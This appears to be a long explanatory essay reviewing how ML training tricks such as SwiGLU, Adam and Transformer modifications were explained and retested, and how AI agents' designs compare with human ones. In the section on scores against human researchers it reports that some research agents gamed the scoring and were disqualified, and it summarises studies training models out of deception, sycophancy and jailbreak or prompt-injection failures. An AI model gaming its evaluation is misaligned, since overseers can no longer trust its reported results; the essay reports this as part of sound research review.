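Batch normalization, warmup and residual scaling are not a representative sample of the tricks humans have found, because all three worked. Researchers spent years explaining them because so many engineers relied on them, and hardly anyone writes a theory of an abandoned trick. LeCun's examples of the telescope, steam engine and airplane have the same bias, since he chose inventions that succeeded. A fairer sample would also include tricks that people adopted with no explanation, and tricks whose gains shrank or vanished when someone else measured them.

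### Gated units in language models

A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies a token's activations x by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = max(xW₁, 0)W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated versions of this layer, including SwiGLU:

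SwiGLU(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, with Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Swish is close to z for large positive numbers and to zero for large negative ones, so xW controls how much of xV gets through. If an entry of xV is 3, the product is about 14.9 when the matching entry of xW is 5, and about −0.1 when it is −5.

The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced its width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. On held-out text, the loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Using Swish without a gate gave 1.683, so the gain came from the gate. Even a gate with no nonlinear function, which multiplies xW by xV, achieved about 70% of the improvement, with a loss of 1.648. Each of these losses came from one long run, but repeated shorter runs varied by about 0.01 or less.

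These ablations are useful, but they don't explain why multiplying two lists should help. Shazeer said he had no explanation: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Engineers adopted the layer anyway. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described gated units as the default in modern language models and the reasons for their advantage as still unclear.

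Lyu and colleagues proposed an explanation based on very wide two-layer networks. How fast such a network learns depends on a matrix K with a row and a column for every training example. The entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example i changes the output for example j. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of K set the fastest and slowest rates of learning, and the largest divided by the smallest is the condition number κ. After t steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value.

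Adding a gate multiplies each entry of K by roughly xᵢ·xⱼ/d, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is about 1 on the diagonal and close to zero for two unrelated examples. If K for two examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so κ = 3. If the gate's factor is 0.2 off the diagonal, the 0.5 becomes 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.9, and κ falls to about 1.2. A step on one example then interferes less with the other, and the bound on the remaining loss after one step drops from 67% to 18%.

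Lyu and colleagues found that gating in image Transformers and GPT-2 hardly changed the gap between training loss and loss on new data. This fits their view that gates speed up training and do little else. But their theorem covers only two-layer networks with random inputs, so their view remains a possible explanation for real language models.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared SwiGLU with an ungated layer that squares the positive numbers and has the same number of weights. The ungated layer scored slightly higher in models of 1.2 and 3 billion weights, though the difference may be noise. Squaring still amounts to a gate in which W and V are the same matrix, because max(z, 0)² equals max(z, 0) multiplied by z. The result is therefore weaker evidence against gating than it seems, and the multiplication may matter more than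 having a separate matrix for the gate.

### Adam's faulty proof

Unlike SwiGLU, which came without an explanation, Kingma and Ba's Adam optimizer came with what they claimed was a proof that its average regret goes to zero. Regret is the difference between the loss the optimizer accumulates and the loss of the best fixed weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found a false step in the proof. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), an earlier version of their paper won one of three best-paper awards at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

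Adam's convergence proof assumed that η/√v, the factor by which Adam multiplies the averaged gradient, never increases. But v is a running average of recent squared gradients, so it falls after a large gradient, and the factor rises. Reddi and colleagues built a small problem in which this makes Adam move away from the optimum.

The problem has one weight x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is C at every third step, where C is above 2, and −1 at the other two. With C = 3, the slopes over three steps add up to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the total loss rises with x and the best choice is x = −1. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves x down by 3η and then up by η twice, so x gets closer to −1 by η every three steps.

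Now use Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the value that Reddi and colleagues' formula gives for C = 3. Once v has settled into its cycle, it is about 8.2 at the steep step and 1.7 and 1.1 at the next two. Adam divides each slope by √v, so the three moves are:

- down by 3η/√8.2, or 1.05η
- up by η/√1.7, or 0.76η
- up by η/√1.1, or 0.97η

The net change in x is an increase of 0.68η. Adam shrinks the one large, informative gradient to about the size of the small ones, and x drifts to +1, the worst point in the range.

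Nobody trains language models with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some problem of this general kind. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, point out that GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which meet this condition because √0.95 is about 0.97. They also extended the result to every choice of the two settings, to AdamW (the version of Adam with weight decay used to train most language models), and to Muon.

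Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the factor cannot rise. A year later, Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in AMSGrad's convergence proof and gave a new proof. According to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

Engineers had good reasons to keep using Adam despite the counterexample. It was built by fixing Adam's settings and then choosing a problem on which they fail. Heilman and Mohanty cite other work showing that if the problem is fixed first, some settings make Adam converge. This is closer to what engineers do when they tune. The harm can also be tiny. In Heilman and Mohanty's example, the slopes are 2 + δ, −1 and −1 with a small δ, and the average regret is 2δ/3. If δ is 0.01, Adam ends up at the worst point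 in the range but loses less than 0.007 per step on average.

A rule allowing only methods with convergence proofs would therefore have approved Adam in 2015 because of a flawed proof and banned it in 2018, even though its results in practice had not changed.

### Transformer changes, retested

SwiGLU and Adam lasted because other people also got good results with them, but most tricks get no such outside check. By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the best-known models used few of them. To find out why, Fedus, Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of these changes in one codebase in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021).

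Their baseline had 223 million weights and two small updates to the original Transformer, one of which put the normalization inside the residual branches. They changed one thing at a time, kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, and in most cases also kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation fixed. They trained every variant on general text for 524,288 steps, then trained it further on three kinds of language task. They also trained a fresh copy of each variant to translate English into German. To measure noise, they repeated the first eighth of the text training five times per variant.

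Only 15 of the 51 variants in the main results ended with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Five of those were gated units, the best of which was SwiGLU at 1.789. Three others had about two to five times as many weights as the baseline. The remaining seven improved the loss by at most 0.017, and one of them ran almost 40% more slowly.

Fixup shows that a change can look safe in one setting and fail in another. Zhang and colleagues had found that it matched layer normalization in translation. In the 2021 tests it came close again, scoring 26.3 in translation against the baseline's 26.6. But its loss on general text was 2.067, and it scored 58.6 against 71.7 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

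Fedus and colleagues considered several explanations for the failures. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to rule out faulty code, and the six who answered all confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, to check whether fixed settings were the problem. Only two improved on the first attempt. The best reduced its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that the changes probably don't carry over between codebases and tasks.

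Their own results support this. Most of the changes that helped were minor, used more weights or computation, or came from the codebase that Fedus and colleagues used for the tests. Shazeer was one of the researchers, and his experiments with gated units had used almost the same model and training task. The 2021 result for SwiGLU is therefore a weaker independent check than it first appears.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 changes, nearly all of them newer. They used a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion weights and judged each change by its average accuracy on 12 language tasks. Three runs of the baseline with different random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

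With 19 comparisons, some of the apparent improvements are probably due to luck. If none of the changes had any effect and each had a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the chance of at least one false success would be 62%. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which moves some normalization layers, gained 0.7 points, but all three attempts to train a model of 3 billion weights with it failed.

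At 3 billion weights, the other changes did better than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training at that size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Some of those gains may be real effects that the smaller test could not separate from noise. But the larger baseline was a single run, and if it scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are.

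A trick can also fail a retest because of how the retest was run. Hyper-connections, which DeepSeek stabilized and then adopted, lowered the score of Zhao and colleagues' smaller model by two points, and the larger model failed to train with them. But Zhao and colleagues left out part of the original design because their shared code didn't support it. They also tested every method with settings that suited the baseline, without tuning for individual changes, so a method could do worse because it needed a different learning rate.

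The choice of measure also matters. One change replaced the softmax function, which makes attention weights add up to 1, with a sigmoid for each weight. This raised the loss on held-out text by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on the 12 tasks by 16 points. Fedus and colleagues had relied mainly on loss, though they also reported task scores.

### Optimizer speedups and weak baselines

Researchers have proposed even more replacements for optimizers. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) lists more than a hundred, most of which had been evaluated only by the people who introduced them. It compares 15 popular ones in 53,760 training runs, across eight problems, four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets, from no tuning to 75 trial runs.

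Schmidt and colleagues found that no optimizer won across all eight of their test problems, and that Adam remained competitive with newer optimizers. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. AMSGrad, the repaired version of Adam, did badly at its default settings, while Adam's defaults worked well on several problems. Switching optimizers often made no more difference than retuning one or rerunning it with new random numbers, and the paper warned that the field "is in danger of being drowned by noise". But the test problems were small and included no Transformers, so the results don't rule out a better optimizer for language models.

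Researchers soon claimed to have found several alternatives, many of them twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of them against AdamW on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about half a billion weights, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating the process from the best values found until no change noticeably improved the loss. They extrapolated the settings for the largest models from these results. They measured speedup by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

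No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup was largest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, their lower loss no longer led to better scores on other tasks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%.

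Much of the missing speedup came from a poorly tuned baseline. Many of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this one setting could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. If AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach some loss at the copied learning rate but only 5 billion at its best one, a new optimizer that also needs 5 billion will seem twice as fast, even though it is no better than a well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned the baseline separately. Their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was one of the most modest, and it came closest to the measured result.

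Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make the comparison fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. This is a problem for the two Transformer studies, which kept settings fixed on purpose. Fedus and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is a sensible requirement for a default in a software library, but a comparison with fixed settings can't show whether a change would help after tuning.

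Even careful benchmarks can disagree. In two similar comparisons published at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of Adam above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. If so, the best optimizer depends partly on batch size, and therefore on how many processors a team has.

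### A missing explanation and a missing effect

SwiGLU is a real improvement over the layer it replaced, but nobody has a tested explanation for it. The optimizer Sophia, by contrast, has a sensible reason to train models faster. It estimates the curvature of the loss in each direction and takes smaller steps where the curvature is high, an idea borrowed from Newton's method. Its inventors reported a twofold speedup over AdamW, but Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup in models below half a billion weights.

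Sophia's inventors did tune AdamW's peak learning rate for the original comparison, but according to Wen and colleagues, the code they used did not fully shuffle the training text. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with properly shuffled data. Nobody could have discovered the problem by examining the theory behind Sophia, because the theory doesn't cover how a program shuffles text.

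Explaining a trick and confirming that it works take different experiments. SwiGLU helps but lacks an explanation, so researchers need to test competing mechanisms. Sophia's benefit is still in doubt, so it first needs testing against a tuned baseline and in a second codebase, and until it passes there is no reason to ask why it works. Batch normalization's gain was established before the debate over its cause, so Santurkar and colleagues could dispute the explanation without doubting the gain.

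People expect a method with a convincing explanation to work, so they may check it less carefully and fail to notice that it has no effect. An engineer in 2020 would have done better choosing the layer that Shazeer declined to explain than many of the better-motivated changes that Fedus and colleagues tested.

### How long explanations took

The table lists Adam and SwiGLU with the three better-known tricks. The last column shows how many years passed after a trick's adoption before researchers used any explanation of it, not necessarily the first, to predict something engineers could act on.

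| Trick | Adopted | First account | What became of it | Years to usable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2015 | A proof that it converges | A counterexample refuted it in 2018 | No clear case by 2026 |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | It reduces internal covariate shift | It failed a direct test in 2018 | 5, for residual networks |
| Residual scaling | 2016 | None | – | 3, for image networks; 9, for Transformers |
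| Warmup | 2017 | Early training changes the network too fast for a high rate | It survives as one of several partial causes | 3, for whether Transformers need it; 9, for how long it should last |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | None | – | None by 2026 |

The counts in the last column end at De and Smith (2020) for batch normalization, at Fixup (2019) and CompleteP (2025) for residual scaling, and at Xiong and colleagues (2020) and Topollai and Choromanska (2026) for warmup.

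Averaging the last column would be a mistake because several entries depend on what counts as adoption or as a usable prediction. Kaiming He and colleagues used warmup in 2015, and counting from then would add two years to both of its figures. The figure for residual scaling could be three years or nine, depending on the kind of network.

Two of the five tricks also have no number yet. Leaving them out would make explanations seem to arrive faster than they do, because the average would include only tricks that someone has explained. The five are famous, and theorists have worked on them far more than on an obscure setting in a software library, which may never get an explanation. Finally, the table includes only tricks that lasted. It can't give a time to explanation for the dozens of Transformer changes that failed retesting in 2021, or for the optimizers that turned out to be no faster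 than a tuned AdamW, because there was little or no gain to explain.

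## How AI-found designs compare with human ones

Language-model agents can write code, run it, read the results and try again. They began designing training methods too recently for anyone to know how long their designs take to explain. Researchers have instead compared these designs with human ones, measuring how similar the two are, how well each performs, and whether the gains carry over to other tasks and larger models.

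### A distance between designs

In *When AI Designs AI*, published in August 2026, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured how far each agent's method was from the nearest human one. They collected 327 human methods for six tasks, including recognizing birds in photographs, labelling emotions in text and forecasting the weather. For each task, language models sorted the parts of these methods into modules by role and listed the options people had used in each module. Experts corrected the result, which the team calls the task's design space. Each method is described by one option per module, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ.

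Take an invented forecasting task with four modules:

| Method | Input scaling | Splitting the series | Main network | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Per series | None | Transformer | One model |
| Human B | Per series | Trend and season | Linear | One model |
| Agent | Per series | Trend and season | Linear | Average of five models |

The agent's method differs from A in three modules and from B in one, so its distance from the human set is 1. If the agent had also chosen a Transformer, its method would differ from each human method in two modules, even if people had used all its parts before.

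The team tested six agents on the six tasks, with and without a folder of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had up to 24 hours on one V100, a GPU from 2017, and could submit up to ten methods for scoring. Of the submitted methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, and another 28.4% differed from one in a single module. Only 3.2% did not fit the design space.

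An agent matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations. Eight of those ten were on the emotion task. On one of the forecasting tasks, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than that of the best human result. In all ten successful configurations, the best method averaged the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain accuracy by using more computation.

The 3.2% figure slightly overstates how much the agents imitated human designs. When an agent used a new option that fitted an existing module, the team added that option to the space, so a new kind of network could still count as inside it. A better measure is the share of the agents' module choices that did not appear in any of the collected human methods, which was 4.7%. Even this is hard to interpret without knowing how far a typical new human method is from earlier ones. SwiGLU, for example, changed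 only one type of layer, so its distance would probably be 1.

The distance also excludes minor code differences and settings such as the learning rate, so even residual scaling might count as no change. An agent could find many such tricks and still appear to have copied a human design.

The agent MLEvolve produced the methods least like human ones. Only 16.4% of its methods were within one module of a human method, compared with 68.1% to 98.8% for the other five agents, and more than half differed in at least three modules. It also had the worst average rank. MLEvolve ran on GPT-5.5, the same language model as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose methods were much closer to human ones. The search procedure, as well as the model, therefore affects how much an agent's methods differ from human ones. But Codex had the second-worst rank, so MLEvolve's poor results may be partly due to something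 the two agents had in common.

None of the 23 methods outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its task. The limit of one day on one GPU probably contributed, because it leaves little time to tune an unfamiliar method. The people who set the human records had no such limit.

### Where the ideas came from

Agents also stayed close to the literature in a much larger collection of designs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed and tested methods in parallel for up to 48 hours, and had to write up each method before testing it. Each method was limited to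 about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

For each behaviour, one family of methods dominated. Against sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. But on two of the behaviours, the agents switched to preference optimization partway through, once it did better than imitating good answers.

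Starting agents from different human ideas made their search more varied, but only briefly. In an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different human ideas, one per agent. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to the same family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly across all eight families. These teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all teams were near 0.4 bits, which is about the entropy of a search with 92% of its methods in one family and 8% in another.

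People and agents sometimes had the same idea. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to answer a question under pressure the same way it would without pressure. The human version focused on prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. It called this "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", but the method is much less strange than the name suggests. If a prompt names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model learns to correct it, and if an otherwise identical prompt names Canberra, the model learns to continue without a correction.

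*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim to originality. Its title refers to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players. The paper presents ASI-ARCH, an architecture search system in which language models propose designs, write the code, train small networks and analyse the results. The system searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, so the work only doubles.

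In 1,773 experiments, ASI-ARCH found 106 designs that Liu, Nan and colleagues called state of the art, a count that became 105 in a later version. They also had a language model classify where the ideas behind the designs came from:

| Designs | Human literature | The system's own experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 105 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| All others | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

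The top designs were less original than the rest. They relied mostly on gates and convolutions, two well-established components, and rarely used anything exotic, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. According to the 2025 abstract, the designs "illuminate previously unknown pathways for architectural innovation". In the later version, which has a plainer title, Liu, Nan and colleagues say instead that the system usually builds on its store of human knowledge, which they consider desirable in such a specialized field.

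Readers scorned the paper when it appeared. Some objected to its boastful title and its comparison with AlphaGo. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that the system had produced a lot of random architectures with similar performance, and that the supposedly best ones had probably just been lucky. The commenter had not rerun any experiments, but the first stage of the search does give reason to suspect luck. It tested networks of only 20 million weights on 500 questions per benchmark. At an accuracy of 50%, such a score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and picking the best of many designs favours the lucky ones. A language model's opinion of the design also made up a third of the selection score. Retesting the promising designs at 340 million weights should have removed some of the luck.

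"State of the art" was also an overstatement. According to *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a follow-up system, the 105 designs were those that beat DeltaNet, the human design the search started from. People had already improved on DeltaNet with newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet. On the scale used by the language model that judged the designs, DeltaNet scored 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet scored 10.

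### Scores against human researchers

Agents have done best against people on problems where one number measures success. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents a problem of this kind. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn from those unreliable labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

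(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 65%, then the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The models had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

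The agents had several advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week worked 112 hours. They could invent methods, whereas the researchers only tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided the search, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

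The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the agents without directions scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, but well short of 0.97. So people contributed to the best result even though they did not design the winning method.

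Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten behaviours. The ideas covered seven of those behaviours. A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.4 and 0.1 give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, while shares of 0.4 and 0 give 0.

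The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, taking an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test or revise it. This is a serious handicap because a method that neglects a single benchmark scores zero, a problem that an agent can see and fix. On three behaviours, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

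Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest would be about five points too high. The bias is smaller when the methods differ in quality, and luck cannot explain the whole result, because on all ten behaviours the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

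### Whether the gains carry over

Some of the agents' methods, like many human tricks, failed on other tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the methods found on chat data to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. That method depends heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

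The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example, combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own guesses, retrains the model and repeats. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original search. If they are right, the trial did not include the method that reached 0.97.

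How well a method transfers depends heavily on what the search rewarded. Chen and colleagues normally scored methods on three to five benchmarks, and the methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When they scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two related benchmarks the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three single-benchmark teams, which trained 453 methods between them. A team's best method had an average effect close to zero on the benchmarks that team had not used.

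Liu, Nan and colleagues condensed the top architectures into general rules and had ASI-ARCH apply them to three other network families. The average benchmark score rose by 2.05 points in the family most like DeltaNet, and by 0.35 and 0.14 in the other two. The last two gains are small enough that picking the best of several variants could account for much of them. At 1.3 billion weights, the five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Comparing designs trained on the same amount of text doesn't account for this extra time and memory.

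*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) presents a newer agent-found design, Context-First DeltaNet, which makes one clear change to an existing design, GDN2. GDN2 stores what it has read in a matrix, and what it retrieves from the matrix depends on the query. The new design adds a vector that contributes the same information to every query. For each token, the vector learns first, and the matrix then learns to correct the remaining error. If the value to predict is 10 and the vector supplies 7, the matrix only needs to supply 3. The search evaluated 63 candidates at a smaller scale, and the winner remained effective at 1.3 billion weights. That is encouraging, but the human-found HybridNorm also did well at about this size before failing at 3 billion.

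Chen and colleagues also ran an early experiment on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its safety training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten behaviours in this model. It could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. The agent had optimized for the same automated audit that produced these scores, so the true difference may be larger. Still, this dataset came closer to practical use than the result of the Sonnet 4 trial did.

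### Complexity and "alien" ideas

An agent that keeps whatever raises the score could end up with a design that combines twenty tricks, and nobody could tell what each one contributes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues checked for this by tracking the length of the agents' code and having Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose early in the search and then levelled off, while performance kept improving. They say the agents usually ran ablations, which removed most of the parts that did nothing.

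Chen and colleagues found that the agents' methods grew more complex over the run for all ten behaviours. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each method's written description from 1 to 100, with a standard recipe plus one extra piece rated 16 to 35 and a pipeline of four or five interacting pieces rated 61 to 80. More complex methods had higher scores, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose with time. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link weakened or reversed, so the agents seem to have added parts that did not cause the gains.

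An experiment on sycophancy supports this. Chen and colleagues reran the search with most kinds of training forbidden. When methods could only train the model to imitate good answers, the best one closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the probabilities of a chosen teacher version of itself, the best one closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from one search, but matching the teacher apparently accounted for most of the improvement.

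Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe most of their agents' ideas as intuitive and simple, and a few as "alien". Their example of an alien idea is Overlap Density, which recovered 0.75 of the gap. It decides which of the weak teacher's labels to trust by giving each training example four scores:

- how well a simple classifier can predict the label from the strong model's internal representation of the example
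- how many of the most similar examples have the same label
- how many similar examples there are
- how close the teacher's uncertainty is to a moderate level

The method adds up the four scores with different weights, keeps the better half of the examples and trains the strong model on those. If nine of an example's ten nearest neighbours share its label, the label is probably correct, and if only three do, the teacher may have mislabelled it. Each step is familiar to anyone who works with data, but the combination is unusual, especially the preference for examples on which the teacher's predictions are somewhat uncertain.

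An "alien" idea is therefore one that people would have been unlikely to think of but can still understand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that all the ideas remain understandable for now, and that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This is their own judgment, and they did not test how well outsiders understood the methods.

### Why stronger systems may differ

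Current AI agents mostly recombine human ideas when people reward them only for performance. The models may be incapable of more, or recombining ideas may be the easiest way to score well. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes ideas from language models as often coherent but "available", meaning that many researchers could have proposed them. It proposes searching for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to reach.

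Chen and colleagues tried something similar by adding one rule to their search. An agent could train a method only if another language model, after searching the literature, judged the method sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, about the same as the winning methods found without the rule. The more novel method for power seeking was far safer in the audits, but the one for sycophancy was worse than the winner found without the rule and barely better than no training.

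The novelty scores come from language models, which may share the agents' blind spots. *When AI Designs AI* avoided such judges because their judgments depend on the model used. But if the scores are even roughly right, the same model can produce much less conventional methods when the search requires them. In that case, how conventional its methods are by default is weak evidence of what it could produce.

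More computing power alone might not make AI-found designs more original. ASI-ARCH used 20,000 GPU hours, and only about a tenth of its ideas counted as original. A more capable model could produce designs that are more original or less. It might use the literature better and find the best combination of known parts sooner. Or it might better predict which strange ideas will work, so that departing from human designs would no longer reduce performance, as it usually did in *When AI Designs AI*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and propose training agents to be legible.

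All of these studies used tasks with quick, automatic scoring, and most trained small models for a few hours at most. Such tasks favour methods that improve scores quickly, so the studies may have missed unconventional designs that need long training or a large model. A useful test would be to repeat the module-distance comparison with each new generation of models, first on the same tasks and then with more compute. If the methods moved further from human ones while their scores did not fall, that would be the first measured sign that the present pattern was ending.

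## Designs that can be read but not explained

Wen, Qiu and colleagues judged for themselves that their agents' ideas were understandable. A stricter check is to have outsiders read a machine-found design and try to work out why it performs well. Two researchers in France did this with packing rules found by an automated search at Google DeepMind. The rules fit on a page and contain no trained weights, so they should be among the easiest machine-found designs to understand.

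### Packing rules from a program search

In bin packing, items of different sizes have to go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The standard rules are simple. First-fit uses the first bin in the list with enough room, and best-fit uses the bin with the least free space that can still hold the item.

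*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which looks for better rules by rewriting code. For bin packing, people write a program that packs the items and counts the bins, but leave open the function that scores each bin. Each item goes into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch starts with best-fit as that function. It prompts a language model to write a new version based on two earlier ones, tests the result, and keeps it for later prompts if it runs correctly. The search favours high-scoring and shorter programs, and takes about a million samples from the language model.

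The rules FunSearch found beat best-fit. On the largest of four standard test sets, best-fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the FunSearch rule used 2.47% more. On 100,000 items from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems, the excess was 3.79% for best-fit and 0.03% for the FunSearch rule. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports ten runs of the search on Weibull data, all of which produced rules that beat best-fit.

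Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. In a pure mathematics problem, they were looking for large sets of vectors with 12 coordinates. When they read the winning program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. Searching only for sets with this symmetry let them handle up to 24 coordinates and raise a related lower bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The record before their work was 2.2180.

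### A rule that makes sense by hand

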